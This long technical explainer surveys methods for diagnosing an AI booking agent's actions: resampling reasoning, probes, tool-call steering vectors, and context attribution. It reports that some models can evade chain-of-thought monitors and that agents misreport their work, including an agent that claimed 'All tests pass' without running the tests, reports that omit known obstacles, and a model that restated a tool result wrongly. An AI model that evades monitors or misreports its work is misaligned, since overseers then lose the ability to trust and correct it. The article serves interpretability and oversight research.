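| Buy the $460 fare | 80 | 35 |
| Ask the traveller | 10 | 45 |
| Search for a cheaper fare | 10 | 20 |

One way to measure the difference is the total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions:

TV = ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)| = ½ (0.45 + 0.35 + 0.10) = 0.45

Here p(a) is the share of runs that end in action a when the line is kept, and q(a) is the share when it is resampled. The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no action in common. Two batches of 100 runs would differ by about 0.06 on average by chance alone, so 0.45 would be a large effect.

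A small distance would be harder to interpret, because the new sentence might restate the claim in other words, or the model might repeat it two lines later. The company should therefore separate the replacements that still mention a $500 budget from those that don't, and check whether the claim reappears later.

Even a large effect would show only that the line influenced the purchase, not why the model wrote the line. The $500 might have come from the note in memory or the plan, or it might have had no source.

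### Looking for a plan in the activations

None of these tests can find a plan that the model didn't write down. To find those plans, researchers look at activations, and most of what they have found concerns a single future item, such as a word. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes Claude writing a rhyming couplet. The word "rabbit" was active before Claude began the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed it, Claude ended the line with "habit" instead. This shows that Claude was using the plan, although the plan covered only one line.

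The probes in *Beyond the Black Box* predict whether an agent's next step needs a tool. Other probes predict the final answer to a question. Mouseli and Moayedi note that Cox and colleagues (2026) could sometimes decode this answer before the reasoning began. Young reports that Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often commit to an answer early and keep writing. These probes may predict an answer thousands of tokens ahead, but none of the probes described here recovers a series of subgoals, so none could show whether the booking agent was already planning the $460 purchase when it made its first search.

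On an easy question, a probe may also predict the answer early because the question largely determines it. The reasoning may still be a useful check.

A readable internal state may also have little influence on the action. Mouseli and Moayedi asked Qwen3-8B whether a file was locked, without letting it reason. It was almost always right when the last stated value was still current. Yet in runs without reasoning, 106 of its 112 violations on log files involved a file whose last stated value was "locked" and still current. Activation patching showed that the answer about the lock and the command to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt.

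### Faithfulness and monitorability

Someone who wants to stop a bad purchase may not need to know its exact cause. Monitorability is how well a reader can detect or predict what matters about a model's behaviour, such as whether it will cause harm. Young cites Meek and colleagues (2025), who show that reasoning can be monitorable without being faithful. If the booking agent writes "budget: $500", a monitor that has the traveller's $300 limit can block the payment, whatever made the model choose that flight. Reasoning can also be faithful without being monitorable, for example when it is too long or too cryptic for anyone to follow in time.

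Neither property guarantees that the reasoning helps its reader. In *Thoughts without Thinking*, Manuvinakurike, Moss and colleagues (2025) built a pipeline of agents to guide factory technicians and tested it on toy vehicle assembly. They compared three ordinary models with three reasoning models of similar size. The reasoning models gave worse answers, and the quality of their reasoning correlated only weakly with that of their answers. The researchers conclude that chain of thought in such a pipeline gives "explanations without explainability".

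In one example, a user asked what a toy truck's dump box was connected to. In its reasoning, the model shifted from the toy to real machinery and concluded that the box was connected to a transmission and clutch, and its answer repeated the mistake. A technician who read the reasoning could have seen where it went wrong, but not why. Manuvinakurike and colleagues suggest that the retrieval agent may not have supplied the right instructions, or that the model relied instead on what it knew about real trucks. The first cause would lie outside the answering agent's text.

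The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and date from early 2025, so their worse answers are weak evidence about current systems. The weak correlation also doesn't test whether the reasoning caused the answers, since the dump-box answer seems to follow its bad reasoning closely. The stronger point is that one agent's chain of thought can't show what another agent failed to pass on.

Developers' more pressing concern is that monitorability is getting worse. Gizmodo recounts that in 2025, researchers including several from OpenAI called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile". According to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, the model card for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, reported a "substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models.

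OpenAI says that Astra-class models could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions. It also says that the evidence comes largely from adversarial tests, that the risk may mostly be confined to tasks that need little reasoning, and that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate safety restrictions overall. These caveats make the finding less alarming for ordinary use, but a company that relies on a monitor needs it to work under adversarial conditions too. According to thezvi's commentary *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, which quotes the GPT-6.2 Astra card at length, the card reports that the model is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitoring in some tests. The commentary also says that monitors with access to both the reasoning and the actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

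In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) measured how well models solve problems without writing any reasoning and how far models can control what their reasoning contains. Better base models and some architecture changes improved the first ability, while reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase the second. The researchers acknowledge that both measures are imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more capable.

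### Reasoning without text

Written reasoning is informative partly because models need it for long calculations. A network can do only a limited number of computations in sequence before it has to produce a token. The model can continue a calculation past that limit by writing an intermediate result and reading it back, which also makes the intermediate result visible. If the network can do more before each token, less of the work has to appear as text.

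A looped Transformer does this by passing activations through the same layers several times. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used the technique in Astra, which alarmed several safety experts. They feared that other companies would adopt it and go further, until models' reasoning was completely opaque to people. They weren't necessarily claiming that the technique had made Astra harder to monitor, so the drop in monitorability isn't good evidence against it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

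If a model did all its reasoning this way, investigators could not plant a hint and look for it in the text, or resample a sentence. They could still change the context and replay the run. With access to the activations, they could also use probes and patching, but these methods would have to recover whole chains of reasoning, and at present they mostly recover single items.

### Asking the agent afterwards

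The travel company could ask the booking agent why it bought the ticket. This takes little effort, works with a hosted model and allows follow-up questions. Kim and colleagues (2025) argue for a more ambitious version, in which the model works out what a person already understands and adapts its explanations over several turns. They accept that this dialogue may be less complete than inspecting the model, and that it is less suitable for high-stakes cases where the model may be deceptive.

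The main problem is that a model may invent the reason it gives, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1 in an addition problem. The model generates its explanation in a new pass, from whatever is still in its context. *Verify Before You Commit* (2026) warns that agents' plans and reasons for using tools may also be plausible justifications that don't cause their actions.

Reports about actions can at least be checked. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared the last message of each coding session with its log and found that it referred to 9.4 per cent of the actions on average. Some omissions are unavoidable, because a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. A final message may also cover only the last of several requests. Some of the claims are more worrying than the omissions. For example, one agent reported "All tests pass" although it had only searched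 the test files, not run them.

When an agent had departed from its plan, its report also tended to resemble the plan more closely than the log (the correlation was 0.55). Short logs could produce part of this pattern, since they have little room to match either the plan or the report, but the effect barely shrank when the researchers controlled for length. They don't claim that the agents meant to mislead anyone. For an investigator, this means the final report is least reliable in the runs where the plan is also a poor guide to what happened. According to the GPT-6.2 card, as quoted by thezvi, both GPT-6.2 models had a related fault and were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when they reported their work.

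Explanations can be better when the explainer works from an organised record. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) compared a model that explained the raw trace with a system that first turned the trace into a structured, step-by-step account. In 104 comparisons, covering 26 traces on four criteria, people preferred the structured system 80 times and the direct explanation once. The direct explanations seemed fairly complete and fluent but were less faithful to the trace. Even the better system can explain only what the trace contains, so the company would still need a replay to learn whether the $500 note affected the purchase.

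## Explaining tool calls

The log of the $460 booking contains one payment call, with a fare, a passenger and a card. Someone who wants to explain that call has four questions to answer:

| Question | In the $460 booking | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to call a tool | Why did the agent pay instead of asking the traveller? | Activations, replay |
| Which tool to call | Why did it buy the fare instead of holding it for a day? | Activations, replay |
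| With what arguments | Why did it enter the $460 fare? | Earlier tool results, replay; activations so far help little |
| What the tool did | Did the airline charge the card and issue a ticket? | The tool's logs and the airline's records |

Methods that read activations can help with the first three. They can't answer the fourth, because the tool runs outside the model.

### Whether to call a tool

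Many models begin a tool call with a special marker. If that marker is the most likely first token of the model's turn, the model is about to call a tool; otherwise, it is about to reply in words. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (Gong, Han et al., 2026) uses this test to look for the decision inside Qwen3-8B, with its chain of thought switched off.

The researchers needed pairs of prompts that were almost identical but led to different decisions. In coding tasks, changing one verb was enough. The model called a tool that writes files when asked to "write" a function, but answered in text when asked to "discuss" the same function. They collected 500 such pairs, using 300 to find the mechanism and 200 to test it.

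The first experiment patched activations from the "write" prompt into the "discuss" prompt, one network layer and one token at a time. Patching had the most effect at the verb in early layers, and at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its turn, in later layers. At layer 24 of 36, patching that last token restored the tool call in all held-out pairs.

They then averaged the difference between the two activations at that point:

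μ = (1/N) Σ [h(execution prompt i) − h(analysis prompt i)]

Here h is the activation at layer 24 and the last prompt token, and N is 300. An execution prompt has a verb like "write", and an analysis prompt has one like "discuss". Gong and colleagues call μ the tool-call vector. Adding it to the activations of analysis prompts raised the marker's average score from 25.11 to 32.50, slightly above the 32.28 of execution prompts, and the model opened a call every time. Subtracting it from the activations of execution prompts stopped every call.

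They also tested the same direction on requests unlike the coding pairs:

| Setting (Qwen3-8B) | Calls suppressed by removing the vector | Calls induced by adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out coding pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Web search, database queries and email | 100% | 100% |
| Requests with no action verb | 93.1% | Not tested |
| Customer-service runs | 36.7% | 70.0% |

The last row comes from τ²-Bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. The contexts had 5,385 to 15,690 tokens, and the agent could choose from 16 to 43 tools. Random vectors of the same size suppressed 1.5 per cent of calls and induced none, so the effect in these longer runs depends on the vector's direction and isn't just the result of disturbing the network.

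Still, the vector has much less control here than in the coding pairs. One likely reason is that the researchers kept only coding pairs in which the execution verb produced a call and the analysis verb didn't, so the perfect score applies only to requests where a single word determines whether the model makes a call. In a long conversation, the customer's last message and the results of earlier calls may also favour a call. After the researchers removed the vector, the model still opened a call at 63 per cent of the decision points.

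The drop also varies between models. Removing the vector suppressed 61 to 97 per cent of calls in the six other models tested. Adding it induced calls on 7.5 to 92 per cent of text turns across all seven models. The lowest figure was for Qwen3.5-4B, even though its vector came from conversations in the same telecom domain as the test.

A strong edit can also suppress tool calls regardless of its direction. On requests with no action verb, a random vector at 1.5 times the usual strength suppressed 73.8 per cent of Qwen3.5-9B's calls. The tool-call vector suppressed all of them, but most of that effect did not depend on its particular direction.

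The vector is a convenient place to intervene in a computation that is spread widely through the network. Gong and colleagues ranked the connections in Qwen3-8B by estimated effect and had to keep the top 100,000 to recover 81 per cent of the difference between a tool call and a text reply.

If the travel company's booking agent ran on an open-weight model, the company could measure how far the model's activations pointed along such a vector just before the payment. A high value would show that the agent was about to call some tool, which the company already knows from the log, but not why. The experiments also cover only a model that acts without reasoning first. If the booking agent decided on the purchase in its chain of thought, resampling that reasoning would be a better test.

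### A tendency to call that some requests suppress

Gong and colleagues found that the rest of the prompt, not the verb "write", creates a strong tendency to call a tool, and that analysis verbs such as "discuss" suppress it.

An agent's prompt usually contains role instructions, definitions of the tools and a format template, which explains how to write a call. The researchers removed these parts in different combinations and measured the average probability that Qwen3-8B would open a call. They compared analysis verbs with neutral ones such as "consider" and "handle":

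| Parts of the prompt kept | Neutral request | Analysis request |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0.85 | 0.004 |
| Role instructions and format template | 0.95 | 0.41 |
| Format template only | 1.00 | 0.995 |
| Role instructions and tool definitions | Below 0.000001 | Below 0.000001 |

With only the format template, the model was almost certain to open a call, although the prompt defined no tools. The tool definitions made the model more responsive to the wording of the request. The last row is less surprising, because without the template the prompt doesn't specify that a call begins with that marker. The tendency also depends on the model having a task, since greetings and unrelated questions produced no calls even with the full prompt.

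To study the suppression, the researchers used transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate what one part of the network adds to the activation as a sum of a few active features. In layers 20 to 23, features that were more active on analysis prompts contributed about twice as much to the difference between the two kinds of prompt as features that were more active on execution prompts. Most of the main ones suppressed tool calls. When the researchers switched off five of these, the call rate on analysis prompts rose from 3.0 to 25.5 per cent. When they instead switched off randomly chosen suppressing features from the same layers, the rate was 2.5 per cent.

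This is causal evidence that the five features suppress tool calls. But about three quarters of analysis prompts still produced no call, so the features are only part of the mechanism.

The suppression depends on whether the request fits the tool. Requests using "review" led to a call 4 per cent of the time when the only tool wrote files, and every time when the tool submitted reviews. Similarly, "find me a flight under $300" might suppress a call to a payment tool less than "tell me what's available under $300". The travel company could test this without access to activations by rewording the request or the format template and replaying the step many times.

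### Probes for need and risk

A company may care more about whether the agent should have called a tool. The tool-need probe in *Beyond the Black Box* predicts this just before each action. It was right on 75.3 per cent of held-out steps for GPT-OSS 20B and 71.4 per cent for Gemma 3 27B. About half the steps required a tool, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

In a replay of 760 held-out runs, GPT-OSS failed to call a tool at 34.2 per cent of the steps that required one, and the probe flagged about 75.5 per cent of these missed calls. It flagged 74 per cent of all steps that required a tool, so the need was no harder to detect before a missed call. However, the probe also flagged 225 of the 966 steps that required no tool, so anyone reviewing its warnings would see many false alarms.

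The tool-risk probe sorts calls into low, medium and high risk. Its accuracy was 90.3 per cent for GPT-OSS and 88.5 per cent for Gemma. Most calls were low-risk, so a program that always answered "low" would have scored 88.8 and 86.7 per cent. The probe is more useful than that program because it recognised 49 of 69 high-risk calls for GPT-OSS and 61 of 89 for Gemma, all of which the program would have missed.

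The risk levels come from a keyword scheme. Searches and lookups count as low risk, creating files as medium, and changing passwords, sending messages or running commands as high. On BFCL, a different set of function-calling tasks, the probe's prediction matched the assigned level in fewer than half of cases. In one stock-trading example, it rated a lookup of account information as high risk.

Both probes use sparse-autoencoder features, and they generally scored lower than probes trained directly on the raw activations. The raw-activation probes scored 81.8 per cent on tool need for GPT-OSS and 81.0 per cent for Gemma, and they also did better on risk. On BFCL, they did better in three of the four comparisons. The exception was tool need for GPT-OSS, where the sparse-feature probe scored 87.6 per cent and the raw-activation probe 84.7 per cent.

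*Beyond the Black Box* accepts the lower accuracy because an auditor can inspect the features behind a warning. But the features explain too little to make this a good trade. The labels of the top tool-need features include "numbers and numerical data", "legal and formal language" and "nouns: projects, systems, structures". If the monitor warned that the booking agent had skipped a fare search, these labels would hardly help anyone find out why. Two of GPT-OSS's top five tool-need features, for legal language and for coordinates and measurements, are also among its top five for risk.

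Gemma's risk features are easier to interpret. All five listed concern passwords, logins or accounts, which fits a scheme that classifies authentication as high-risk.

The feature-removal test adds little support. It measures changes in the tool-need probe's answers, not in the agent's behavior, and ten steps per model are too few for a reliable estimate. Removing ten features changed four of the probe's ten answers for GPT-OSS, while removing 200 changed one of ten for Gemma. Sun and Kazakov (2026), in *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams*, describe this test as evidence of a causal effect on tool selection, but *Beyond the Black Box* explicitly leaves that question to future work.

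For now, a team that wants early warnings on familiar tasks would probably do better with the raw-activation probe and could use replay to explain the warnings.

### When the agent doesn't act on the signal

The labels in *Beyond the Black Box* come from reference runs, so a step is labeled as needing a tool if the reference agent called one there. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter definition. Each model attempts every task without tools, and a tool counts as necessary only if the model fails.

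Their tasks ranged from small sums and well-known facts to trillion-scale arithmetic and questions about invented events. The models called tools far more often than necessary. Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Yet a linear probe on activations from the last token of the prompt could predict which tasks needed a tool. Across six models, its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. (AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random task that needs a tool than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5.)

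Telling the models to reason about the need for a tool before acting didn't reliably help. Llama-3.3-70B often described a call without producing a valid one, and its accuracy fell from 83.1 to 47.9 per cent. The probe's AUROC for the same model was 0.94.

Sun and colleagues then used the probe to choose the opening sentence of the model's turn, which the model continued. If the probe predicted that no tool was needed, they inserted "I can solve this directly without using a tool", and otherwise they inserted a sentence saying the opposite. Averaged over the six models, tool calls fell by 38 per cent and accuracy by only 1.7 percentage points. Prompting the models to use tools sparingly reduced calls by a similar amount but lowered accuracy by 8.4 points.

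The title's claim that agents "already know" when to call tools goes further than this evidence. The activations contain enough information to predict whether the model would fail, but some of that information could be obvious from the request, such as the length of the numbers to multiply. Difficulty doesn't seem to be the whole explanation, because the AUROC stayed between 0.83 and 0.96 when the researchers looked at easy, medium and hard tasks separately. The inserted sentence shows that the probe's prediction is useful to an engineer, but not whether the model uses the same information when it decides.

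The result still matters for diagnosis. Suppose the booking agent never looked up the traveller's current limit, but a reliable probe showed that its activations already indicated a need for the lookup. Adding more information to the context might not fix the fault. The company might have more success changing the prompt or making the harness require the lookup before any payment.

### Which tool, and with what arguments

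Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models*, studied how a model chooses between tools. For each tool, they averaged the activations at the last prompt token over two or three example requests to get a "tool vector". To change the model's choice from one tool to another on a new request, they steered it with the difference between the two tool vectors. On a list of 15 invented tools, this switched the call to the intended tool in 56 to 78 per cent of tool pairs, depending on which of eight models they used. Without steering, the models named that tool at most 1 per cent of the time.

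At the network's last layer, the edit could work just by making the new tool's name more likely as the next word. The researchers therefore compared their direction with one built only from the tool names. In the middle of the network, their direction switched more calls than the name-based one in all three models they checked, which suggests that part of the choice happens before the model starts to produce a name.

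The method works poorly for similar tools, which are often the ones an investigator needs to tell apart. It never switched a call between "send_email" and "send_message". An edit at the last network layer changes only the first token of the answer, so it also often fails when two names begin with the same token. On real services from ToolBench, where related tools share a first token, the edit usually produced a tool from the right group, but it produced the right tool in only 23 to 37 per cent of pairs. A travel company with tools called "book_now" and "book_hold" could have the same problem.

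Reading an agent's tool choice from its activations is less informative than changing that choice. A separate language model that saw only the user's request could predict the correct tool about as accurately as a prediction from the activations. A correct prediction from activations may therefore reflect the topic of the request more than the agent's decision.

Wu and colleagues also found that a tool call was more likely to be wrong when the request was about equally close to two tool vectors. Predicting errors this way gave an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.78 across four models. This is too unreliable for blocking payments automatically, but it could help a team choose which calls to check.

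In the $460 booking, the agent may have chosen the right payment tool but given it the wrong fare. There is much less research on argument errors like this. According to *Getting the Parameters Right* (2026), earlier work treats each call as a single unit, and the one earlier attempt to detect bad calls from activations gives the whole call one yes-or-no label. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) probes for tool-call errors in 18 models, with 750 examples for each, using activations from the final token, after the model has written its response. A warning at that point could still stop the harness from making the payment, but one label for the whole call wouldn't tell the company whether the fare, the date or the passenger was wrong.

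Experiments by Wu and colleagues suggest that some arguments follow from the tool's name. When they edited Gemma 3 4B's activations to switch a request for Apple's share price from a stock tool to a search tool, the model replaced the ticker "AAPL" with the query "Apple stock price". Supplying the new name without editing the activations led to similar changes. Their attempts to control the value of an argument failed. To learn why the agent entered $460, the company would do better to change the price limit or the search results and replay the call.

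### Dependencies between calls

A tool call's arguments often come from the results of earlier calls. For example, a search returns a flight number, and the booking agent copies it into the payment. Sun and Kazakov tested whether a model's activations reflect these links.

Researchers first used the logs to map which tool calls depended on earlier ones. They counted two calls as linked if the later call's arguments contained at least four consecutive characters from the earlier call's output. They then trained a linear probe on the activations of Qwen3-32B to predict which pairs of calls were linked. The data came from 105 runs of a retail customer-service agent and contained 1,129 pairs, 286 of them linked.

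The probe's AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.792 for a classifier given only the position of each call in the run and 0.830 for one also given the tool names and the overlap between texts. The activations therefore added only a little. They added more for indirect links, where one call feeds another through a third. The probe reached 0.986 on these links, compared with 0.823 for position alone. In a benchmark where the model plans all its calls at once, the activations added nothing beyond position.

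The probe seems to respond more to the structure of the run than to particular values. The predicted links barely changed when the researchers replaced an identifier in a tool's output with another valid one, but changed substantially when a tool returned an empty result. The comparison is suggestive, although a later call would have used only 32 of the 120 replaced identifiers.

Sun and Kazakov also patched activations at the earlier call, using runs that differed in one link. This slightly shifted the probe's reading at the later call, but the agent's next call never changed. The same happened with Llama-3.3-70B. So the information travels through the network, but there is no evidence yet that the agent relies on it.

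Someone with complete logs doesn't need the probe for these links, since the labels came from the logs. The probe would be more useful for dependencies that text matching misses, such as when the agent converts a price to another currency or makes a second call only because the first succeeded. The matching rule doesn't label such cases as links, so the experiment can't show whether the probe detects them.

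### From a claim back to a tool result

The same kind of matching can help check what an agent tells its user. Suppose the booking agent writes, "The cheapest direct flight was $460." The company could trace this claim in five steps:

1. **Find the value.** Search every tool result that the agent received before it made the claim. The four-character rule would miss a price stored as "460", while a shorter minimum would produce more accidental matches. Comparing values only between fields of the same kind, such as prices with prices, reduces the accidents.
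2. **Look for other sources.** The same number could also appear in the user's message, a stored note or another tool's output. A match shows where the number could have come from, and several matches leave the source uncertain.
3. **Check the call behind the result.** The fare may be real but belong to the wrong date, or the agent may have forgotten to ask for direct flights.
4. **Check the tool against its source.** Compare the result with the airline's own record for that moment, not with a new search.
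5. **Change the result and replay.** If the search now returns $430 and the agent still says $460, the figure probably came from somewhere else.

The last step matters because an agent can receive one answer from a tool and report a different one, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with the rigged arithmetic tool.

Some claims have no matching text in the tool's output. If the agent says that two tickets cost $920, the company has to find the single fare and redo the arithmetic. A claim that a flight is the cheapest is harder to check, because it depends on every other flight in the list. The company needs both the full result from the search tool and the version that reached the model, in case the harness cut off cheaper fares.

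The harness can give each tool result an identifier and require the agent to cite one for every factual claim. A program can then check whether the claimed value appears in the cited result. The agent could still settle on a value first and then find a result that contains it, so a valid citation supports the claim but doesn't show how the agent arrived at it.

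## Tracing the influence of memory and context

The booking agent could have acted on the old $500 limit only if some version of the stored note had reached its context. The model's parameters, often called weights, also hold knowledge, such as roughly what flights cost. The company can print a context and search a database, but it can't list the facts in the weights or delete one for a test.

### From a saved note to an action

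A price limit from an old trip goes through several stages before it can affect a new booking, and each stage can introduce a different fault:

| Stage | What can go wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The agent saves "limit $500" without the trip it applied to | The original message, linked to the note |
| Summarising | The summary drops the limit or merges it with another one | The text before and after |
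| Storing | An update keeps the wrong value or changes its date | Every version of the entry, with the operation that produced it |
| Retrieving | The search returns the old limit and misses a newer one | The query and the ranked results, including those below the cut-off |
| Placing in the context | The harness cuts the note or leaves out its date | The exact context |
| Using | The model ignores or misreads the note | A replay without the note |

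A retrieval log shows only that a search returned the note. The harness might have cut the note from the context, or the note might not have affected the model's output. The replay in the last row tests whether the note changed the purchase.

### What summaries and updates lose

*LMLineage* (2026) recounts a publicly reported incident in which an AI assistant deleted business emails after compaction removed a "do not delete" instruction from its context. Nobody had an objective way to tell what else the compaction had removed. Saving the text before and after each compaction would have made this possible, although with an encrypted method like Codex's, the company could read only the text from before compaction.

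The amount lost depends heavily on how the harness shortens the text. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, tested agents on simulated customer support, IT operations and personal-assistant tasks. In the hardest tasks, one session established a fact, such as an agreed refund, a later session changed it, and a final session required the new value. When the memory shortened text only by cutting it, GPT-4.1 mini succeeded in 0, 15 and 0 per cent of these tasks in the three domains. When a language model rewrote the summary after every session, the rates were 100, 70 and 100 per cent. But each history had only four to six sessions, so the summariser had little to leave out, and it might do worse with a year of bookings.

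*MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) examines failures in several memory systems, including Mem0, which uses a language model to extract facts from conversations. Mem0 tended to keep general information about users and drop the specifics. It also sometimes changed an entry's timestamp during an update without changing its content. A system with these faults could turn "no more than $300 for this trip" into "prefers cheap flights", or make a limit from last year look current.

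### Support and influence

An agent can have correct information in its context and still not use it. Mishra and Mishra tested an agent with a memory that retrieves old text by similarity. In 55 of the hardest tasks, the retrieved text included the correct, updated value, but the agent acted on it in only 30. One reason was that the search often returned the old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. The agent then sometimes picked the old value, asked the user or averaged the two.

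The true number may be slightly higher than 30, because a program counted a value as used only if it appeared in the agent's tool calls. A person checked 100 cases and disagreed with the program on seven, all of them real uses that the program had missed. Matching text is usually weak evidence of influence, but it is stronger here because the researchers had made sure that the value wasn't available anywhere else, and agents without memory never succeeded.

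An agent can also have good reason not to act on a memory. In a small test, Claude Opus 4.8 quoted the updated refund correctly and then asked for a supervisor's approval, because the only evidence for the change was its own earlier messages repeating the user's claim. The benchmark counted this as a failure.

The company has to distinguish whether the $500 note supports the $460 purchase from whether it influenced the purchase. The note supports the purchase because the fare is within the limit, and this would be true even if the agent had never read the note. The note influenced the purchase only if the agent would have been more or less likely to buy the ticket without it. The traveller's $300 limit could also have influenced the purchase without supporting it, if the agent misread the limit as $300 each way and allowed $600 for the return trip.

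*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which identifies sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which identifies sources that caused the model to generate it. A model's citations are usually corroborative, but an investigator needs contributive attribution to find a misread instruction.

### Removing items from the context

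The simplest measure of influence is leave-one-out:

influence(i) = log p(action | context) − log p(action | context without item i)

The item can be a note, a message or a single sentence. A positive score means the item made the action more likely, and a negative score means less likely. The probability of an action is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the calculation requires those token probabilities. If a hosted model doesn't provide them, the company can estimate the action's probability from repeated replays.

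The company can also score only part of an action, such as the fare, given everything the model wrote before it. This can hide the influence of a note. If the agent's reasoning already contains "The budget is $500", deleting the original note but keeping that line may barely change the probability of the purchase. To see that influence, the company would have to delete the note and let the model write its reasoning again.

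Leave-one-out takes one run of the model for every item, which is slow for a long context. ContextCite instead removes random subsets of the items, measures the probability of the original output each time, and fits a simple surrogate model to the results:

logit p(output | subset) ≈ b + Σ wᵢvᵢ

Here vᵢ is 1 if item i is in the subset and 0 if it isn't, and the weight wᵢ is the item's score. The logit, log(p/(1−p)), converts a probability into a number without upper or lower limits, which suits a linear model better. The fitting method, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, which is suitable because a statement usually depends on only a few items. In one example with 98 sentences, Cohen-Wang and colleagues needed 32 runs instead of the 98 that leave-one-out would take.

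In tests with planted instructions, ContextCite ranked the planted text as the most influential item more than 95 per cent of the time. Such text is meant to dominate the output, so an ordinary note would probably be harder to find. *SelfCite* (2025) applied ContextCite to five sets of long-context tasks and reports that the average citation score rose from 64.3 with 32 runs to 68.9 with 256. But a citation score measures how well the cited text supports the output, so it's an imperfect test of a method designed to find influence.

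### Two notes with the same content

Suppose the $500 limit is in the booking agent's context twice, once in a retrieved note and once in a summary of past trips. The probabilities of the $460 purchase (invented for this example) are:

| Copies in the context | Probability of the purchase |
|---|---|
| Both | 0.90 |
| Either one alone | 0.88 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

Removing either copy of the limit alone lowers the purchase's probability by 0.02, and removing both lowers it by 0.70. In the log form above, each copy scores 0.02 and the pair scores 1.50. Ranking items by their leave-one-out scores would make the limit look nearly irrelevant, even though it accounts for most of the purchase's probability.

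The company can avoid this mistake by testing items in groups. It could first remove every item that mentions a price limit from an earlier trip and, if the probability falls sharply, restore them one at a time. Restoring either copy raises the probability from 0.20 to 0.88, so each copy is nearly sufficient by itself and neither is necessary.

Choosing which items to remove together is hard. A context with 100 items has 4,950 possible pairs, and more than two items may contain the same information. Removing one half of the context and then the other can also fail, because copies of the same information may be in different halves. It makes more sense to group items by content, or by origin if the harness recorded it. If a plan, a summary and a handoff all took a limit from one note, all four items belong in the same group.

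ContextCite does better than leave-one-out here because about a quarter of its random subsets contain neither copy. If nothing else varied, a linear fit to the probabilities for the four possible combinations would give each copy a weight of 0.35, which adds up to the full 0.70. But the fit would also predict that removing one copy lowers the probability by 0.35, when the real drop is 0.02. A linear model can divide the credit between the copies but can't represent that one replaces the other. Fitting logits instead of probabilities doesn't remove this problem.

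Overlap of this kind also occurs in real text. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, gave models cybersecurity questions along with six relevant passages. They then tested the highest-scoring passages in two ways:

sufficiency = (accuracy with only those passages − accuracy with no context) / G

necessity = (accuracy with full context − accuracy without those passages) / G

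For Qwen3-32B, the two passages ranked highest by AttriBoT, a fast approximation of leave-one-out, provided most of the accuracy gained from the full context by themselves (sufficiency 0.76), but the other four passages could almost completely replace them (necessity 0.07). *TracLLM* (2025), which combines leave-one-out scores with a search through long contexts, chose better passages in the same test, with a sufficiency of 0.94 and a necessity of 0.32.

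### What the model already knows

Deleting a relevant, correct fact from the context may also change nothing if the model's weights already encode that fact. A low score can therefore mean either that an item was irrelevant or that it duplicated information in the weights.

Trinh and colleagues trained models on the documents behind half of the passages and compared the attribution scores before and after training. The ranking of the passages changed considerably, with agreement between 0.34 and 0.56 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. They also adapted four attribution methods to sort the passages into those the model had learned and those that were new. The best method was right 52 per cent of the time, and guessing would have been right half the time, so the scores gave almost no information about whether knowledge came from the context or the weights. None of the methods was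 designed for this task, so part of the failure may come from the adaptation.

The $500 limit was in a private note from an old trip, so it is unlikely to be in the model's weights unless a developer trained the model on the company's data. Information about typical fares is more likely to be there. If deleting a retrieved page about fares makes no difference, the model may still have relied on what it already knew, and changing the database would not correct that knowledge.

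### Tracing an action through a whole run

In an agent's run, the relevant item may be dozens of steps before the action. Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Why Behind the Action*, reveal a recorded history to the model one item at a time and measure how much each addition raises the probability of the action the agent eventually took:

gain(i) = log p(action | items 1 to i) − log p(action | items 1 to i−1)

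Researchers then examine each sentence in the items with the largest gains. A sentence scores highly if removing it makes the action less likely and the action remains likely when only that sentence is left.

In one run, a customer asked about a late delivery and the agent issued a refund. The method traced the refund to a memory of earlier refunds that had earned high ratings. In another, a financial adviser agent instructed to be frugal recommended a $1,000 chair. The method gave its highest score to the user's earlier report that an expensive laptop had paid for itself. Both explanations are plausible, but Qian and colleagues tested only eight runs, all of which they had constructed, so their results can't provide a useful error rate.

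The gains also depend on the order of the items. If the two copies of the $500 limit came last in the context, the first would raise the probability of the purchase from 0.20 to 0.88 and the second from 0.88 to 0.90. The first would get nearly all the credit only because it came before the other.

Qian and colleagues used an open-weight model, which let them read the probabilities directly. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for hosted models, so it uses small open-weight models to analyse the history in place of the model that acted. The method also takes a question as input, because different parts of an action can have different sources. In the $460 booking, the passenger's name may come from the request and the spending limit from memory.

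The small model chooses between the real action and an alternative without the detail in question. Gradients show how strongly each token in the history affects that choice, and the method gives extra weight to tokens related to the question. Liu and colleagues compared it with the removal methods on 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1. The three accuracy figures in each row below are for three different small models:

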